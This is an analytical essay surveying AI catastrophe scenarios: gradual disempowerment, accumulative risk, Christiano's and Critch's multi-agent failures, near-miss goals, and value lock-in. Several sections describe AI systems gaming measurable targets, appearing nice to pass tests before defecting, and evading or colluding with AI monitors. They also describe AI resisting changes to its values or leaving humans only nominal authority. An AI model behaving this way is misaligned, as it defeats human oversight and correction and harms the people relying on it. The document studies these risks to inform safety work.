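Some countries already live on income that their citizens don't produce. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states that neglect their people, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government. The comparison is still useful because these two countries show that people can live comfortably with almost no power. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has stayed one, so institutions built before such income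 arrives may last. The paper similarly recommends taxing AI early, while governments still have a reason to care what citizens want.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a bargaining model to ask how long AI's need for human help can protect people. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that an AI could produce without human help. An AI that cares nothing about people will give them at most 1 − θ of the world's resources, because their help is worth no more to it than that. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth of them to live as well as they did before AI. Trade can then protect them only until θ reaches 90%, and they may fall below that standard earlier if the AI bargains hard. Mohseni points to the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared once farmers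 had tractors.

The ability to hurt the AI could also protect people. In the model, they can stay as well off as before only if the share they need is less than 1 − θ + γ, where γ is the damage they could do as a fraction of what the AI can produce. If what the AI can produce grows a hundredfold and the damage people can do stays the same, γ falls to a hundredth of its earlier value.

The main objection is that gradual disempowerment is not a separate danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, argues that the convincing versions require either misaligned AI or a few people ending up with most of the power. People who lose their wages can still own shares, and if the machines earn nothing, all the income goes to human owners, whom the state can tax. Perhaps a few dozen people control the United States, China and the leading AI companies. With honest AI advisers, they would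 learn that they were about to lose control and would have every reason to make a deal. The post guesses that if researchers solve alignment, the chance that everybody loses power is about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied in the comments that shares are worth something only as long as the state enforces property rights, and taxes help people only if the state spends the money on them. Both remedies therefore depend on the state, which may stop serving people. He also doubted that those who hold formal power will keep real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend them. Another commenter pointed out that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so English kings lost their power in a way closer to a violent takeover than to a slow drift.

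Much of the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit assumed AI that does roughly what its developer wants. Such an AI in a tax office might serve the tax office, and nobody in particular would be in charge of the result. He conceded that if "aligned" means carrying out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, gradual disempowerment does require misaligned AI. Friendliness in Yudkowsky's 2004 sense would therefore remove the danger, but a method for making AI serve whoever installs it would not. The point about the few dozen people at the top is a good reason to doubt that everyone will lose power, but it gives little reason to think the other eight billion will keep theirs.

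### Many small harms and one shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) thinks that existential risk can build up from harms that people usually treat as issues of ethics or social policy. In the usual story, which she calls "decisive", one superintelligence causes one abrupt disaster. In her "accumulative" story, many lesser disruptions weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

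Weakening several defences at once can greatly increase the risk that they all fail together. Suppose a country has five independent defences against a crisis, such as backup power, trusted news and a working police force, and each fails 10% of the time. All five fail together once in 100,000 crises. If AI-related trouble raises each failure rate to 50%, they fail together once in 32 crises, about 3,000 times as often, even though no single change looks like a threat to civilisation. The risk is higher still if the failure of one defence makes the others more likely to fail.

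In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake recordings are so common that people no longer agree on basic facts, and governments watch everyone. Criminals can break into networks through household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots start. People who have learned to distrust every announcement don't cooperate with the authorities, and governments busy with their own emergencies can't help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

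Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the collapse of modern civilisation wouldn't end humanity because past collapses didn't. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse would spread, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. The world recovered from COVID-19, and she gives no specific reason why the survivors in her scenario could never rebuild. Her account is stronger as a warning about catastrophes that people could eventually recover from.

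In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit both describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In their accounts, every feedback loop makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh mentions that citizens resist surveillance, but this only leads to more surveillance. Jedlička points out that people have often interpreted, fought over and redirected new technologies, so he expects the future to have more turning points than a steady decline would.

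This makes a slow, unopposed decline less likely, but resistance doesn't guarantee safety. Jedlička expects that fear of AI could cause major social conflict before the most advanced systems exist. He compares this to a bank run, in which depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. People can also resist the wrong thing if they sense that something has gone wrong but cannot tell what.

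Kasirzadeh's story does not depend on an AI that has harmful goals or improves itself. Even if engineers had prevented the blackout, the same weakened society would have faced the next shock. A theory of Friendliness would not repair a power grid or restore a newspaper's reputation. Kasirzadeh recommends many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks that could spread between banks. To guard against a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, she recommends central controls closer to those on nuclear weapons.

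### Many machines and nobody steering

In the third kind of story, AI systems do their separate jobs while people lose the ability to direct the whole. The best-known version is *What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). It starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly and badly for goals they can't.

Suppose a city gives an AI the job of reducing reported crime. At first the AI catches burglars. Later it finds that it can lower the number more easily by making complaints harder to file, so the city forbids this and adds a survey of how safe people feel. The AI then learns to make people feel safe without making them safer. Each correction works for a while, but the tricks become harder to spot, and eventually the city needs another AI to look for them, which also has to work towards some measurable target. If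 companies, investors and lawmakers all use AI this way, society ends up steering towards profits, reports and approval ratings, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper". People really get richer for a time, so even careful observers disagree about whether anything is wrong.

Christiano also described a faster ending. Training rewards systems that perform well, and an AI that wants influence will perform well to get it. He didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought they would be hard to remove, since any test for niceness would reward them for seeming nice. They would cooperate as long as people could recover from a widespread failure of automated systems. Once people couldn't, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, a few systems might stop cooperating, and the disruption might lead others to do the same.

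Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, put more emphasis on competition. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells the story of a "production web":

1. Companies buy software that makes management decisions, and those that don't fall behind.
2. The most automated companies mine, build and trade with each other faster than people can follow, until they no longer need anything from companies outside the group.
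3. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so courts and regulators can find no harm to act on.
4. People realise that the companies aren't working for their long-term good, but by then they depend on them for food and housing.
5. The companies gradually use up or spoil things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells the story several times, changing which jobs companies automate first and whether the banks keep up, but the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop one member. Similarly, he argues that correcting or shutting down one AI system might achieve little while the pressure to produce remains. In another of his stories, two countries automate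 their retaliation against each other, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone.

A natural objection is that these disasters require each AI to fail its owner. If a company's AI truthfully told its directors that everyone would die, including them, they would want to stop, and a few governments are powerful enough to make all the companies stop. This is consistent with Christiano's account, which describes what happens if researchers fail to make AI try to do what people intend. It is a stronger objection to Critch, who thinks fixing individual systems may not be enough.

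Looking after people may also cost a company too little to ruin it. Suppose careless companies reinvest 99% of their profits, careful ones reinvest 95% and spend the rest on human welfare, and a company's growth rate is proportional to the share it reinvests. By the time a careless company has grown 10,000-fold, a careful one that started at the same size has grown about 6,900-fold, which leaves it less than a third smaller.

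Mohseni's model is less reassuring, because in it the careless systems may spread until they have nearly everything. Suppose aligned AIs leave a tenth of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. The misaligned ones spread unless they can expect to lose at least a tenth of their resources in penalties. If monitors catch half of them and confiscate half of what each caught AI has, the expected loss is a quarter, which is enough. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, some of them will be misaligned and catch nobody. With these numbers, misaligned AIs die out if they start below 60% of the population and take over if they start above it.

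A modest penalty can therefore hold off the whole process, as long as somebody keeps enforcing it. Contrary to a suggestion by Cappelen and colleagues, Mohseni also concludes that one well-aligned AI is not enough, because another AI with substantial resources can keep everything for itself. A solution to the Friendliness problem would have to be built into nearly every powerful system, or into one strong enough to restrain the others.

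### Goals that are almost right

An AI that is indifferent to people might kill them all, but it has no reason to make them suffer. An AI that has learned a great deal about human values might do worse. If its builders gave it an accurate description of happiness and misery but got one sign wrong, it would use that knowledge to produce as much misery as it could. Even without a reversed sign, an AI that had learned that people should stay alive, but not that their lives should be bearable, might keep billions of people alive in misery.

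OpenAI had a small accident of this kind in 2019. Its researchers were training a language model on human ratings and had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write the text that people had rated worst. It still wrote fluently because its language ability was intact. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem when it had finished.

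Some people infer that partial progress on Friendliness is dangerous, as readers did in the 2012 LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's criticism. An illustration makes the tradeoff clearer:

| | Good future | No people left | Worse than no people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research on Friendliness | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Partial progress | 38% | 60% | 2% |

If a good future counts as +1, an empty one as 0 and one of mass suffering as −h, the research changes the expected value from 0.10 to 0.38 − 0.02h, so it is worthwhile if h is below 14. Someone who thinks a future of mass suffering is a hundred times as bad as a good future is good should prefer no research, even though the research makes a good future almost four times as likely. Yudkowsky's 2005 bound can't distinguish an empty future from one of mass suffering, because it treats all unacceptable outcomes alike.

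One reply is that research can lower the 2% as well as raise the 38%. Builders can design an AI to shut down when it finds a contradiction, as Yudkowsky wanted in 2004. They can also avoid writing down a goal whose exact opposite is a catastrophe, or test whether the goal's sign is reversed before the system has any power.

Another reply is that people are already building machines that know a great deal about human values, whether or not anyone studies Friendliness. The zero in the table's first row depends on careless builders producing an AI with an alien goal. But Betley and colleagues' misaligned model behaved like a human villain. If careless training already leads to near misses, stopping Friendliness research would not prevent them. The argument from partial progress was stronger when people expected the first superintelligence to have a goal as strange as paperclips.

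### Values that nobody can change afterwards

A machine that captures people's values exactly can also do lasting harm if those values are mistaken. An AI with the moral values of 1800 would defend slavery and, by the Gandhi argument, resist anyone who tried to change its values. The better its builders had solved the problem of keeping those values fixed, the longer the error would last. People today probably have moral blind spots too. The treatment of farm animals may be one, and there may be others that nobody has noticed.

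Coherent extrapolated volition was meant to keep an AI from preserving people's present errors, but it works only if the extrapolation goes far enough to correct them. If the AI gives too much weight to present opinion, it will preserve the errors, and if it gives too little, people may not recognise the result as theirs.

Even an AI with good values might leave people nothing to decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI aiming at human welfare could reach much the same end state as gradual disempowerment, without competitors or a harmful final goal. Every time people override it, they may interfere with something it is doing for their benefit, so it has a reason to leave them with authority in name only. The paper compares this to a kind of government, described by the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville, that looks after its citizens but keeps them in "perpetual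 childhood".

Not everyone would count this as a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. A passenger can choose where to go without flying the plane, but does need to be able to change the destination. Mohseni similarly concludes that if people value being able to correct the AI, they are better off than before only if it cares enough about them to accept correction. Accepting correction would also let people change course if the AI's values, or their own, turned out to be wrong.

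### How the risks compare

The first row of the table is the unfriendly superintelligence that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had in mind.

| Risk | Harmful AI goals | Self-improvement | One decisive event | Removed by solving Friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Friendliness problem | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Engineered pandemic | No | No | Unlikely | Only if a Friendly AI then prevents it |
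| Seizure of power | No | No, but it helps | Possibly | Depends on whom the AI serves |
| War between states | No | No, but fear of it is a motive | Possibly | Only if rivals trust the result |
| Gradual disempowerment | Disputed | No | No | Depends on whom the AI serves |
| Accumulating harm | No | No | Only the final shock | Mostly not |
| Failure among many AIs | Usually | No | Possibly | Only if nearly all powerful AIs are Friendly |
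| Near miss | Yes, but almost right | Usually | Probably | Yes, but partial progress may make it worse |
| Permanent fixing of values | Not necessarily | No, but it helps | Not necessarily | Only if the AI allows for moral progress |

A complete solution to the Friendliness problem, if every builder used it, would remove the dangers of an unfriendly superintelligence and a near miss. It would also prevent failure among many AIs, provided that builders adopted it without exception. It would do little about engineered pandemics or accumulating harm until a powerful Friendly AI was running.

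Seizures of power, war, gradual disempowerment and the permanent fixing of values depend on who holds the solution. Mohseni's model suggests that if only a few people control something AI needs, such as advanced chips, they could stay well off long after everyone else has lost their bargaining power. Everyone else's fate would then depend on how those few chose to treat them.

The rows also overlap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios in a single category, gradual loss of control, although Kasirzadeh's ends in collapse and Kulveit's might leave society functioning. Christiano's "whimper" is close to gradual disempowerment with less obedient machines, and Critch's automated war is also a war between states. If gradual disempowerment leaves a few owners in charge, the outcome is much like that of a coup.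 Someone who gives each of these a 5% chance therefore can't add the figures to get the total risk, because a single course of events could fit several rows.
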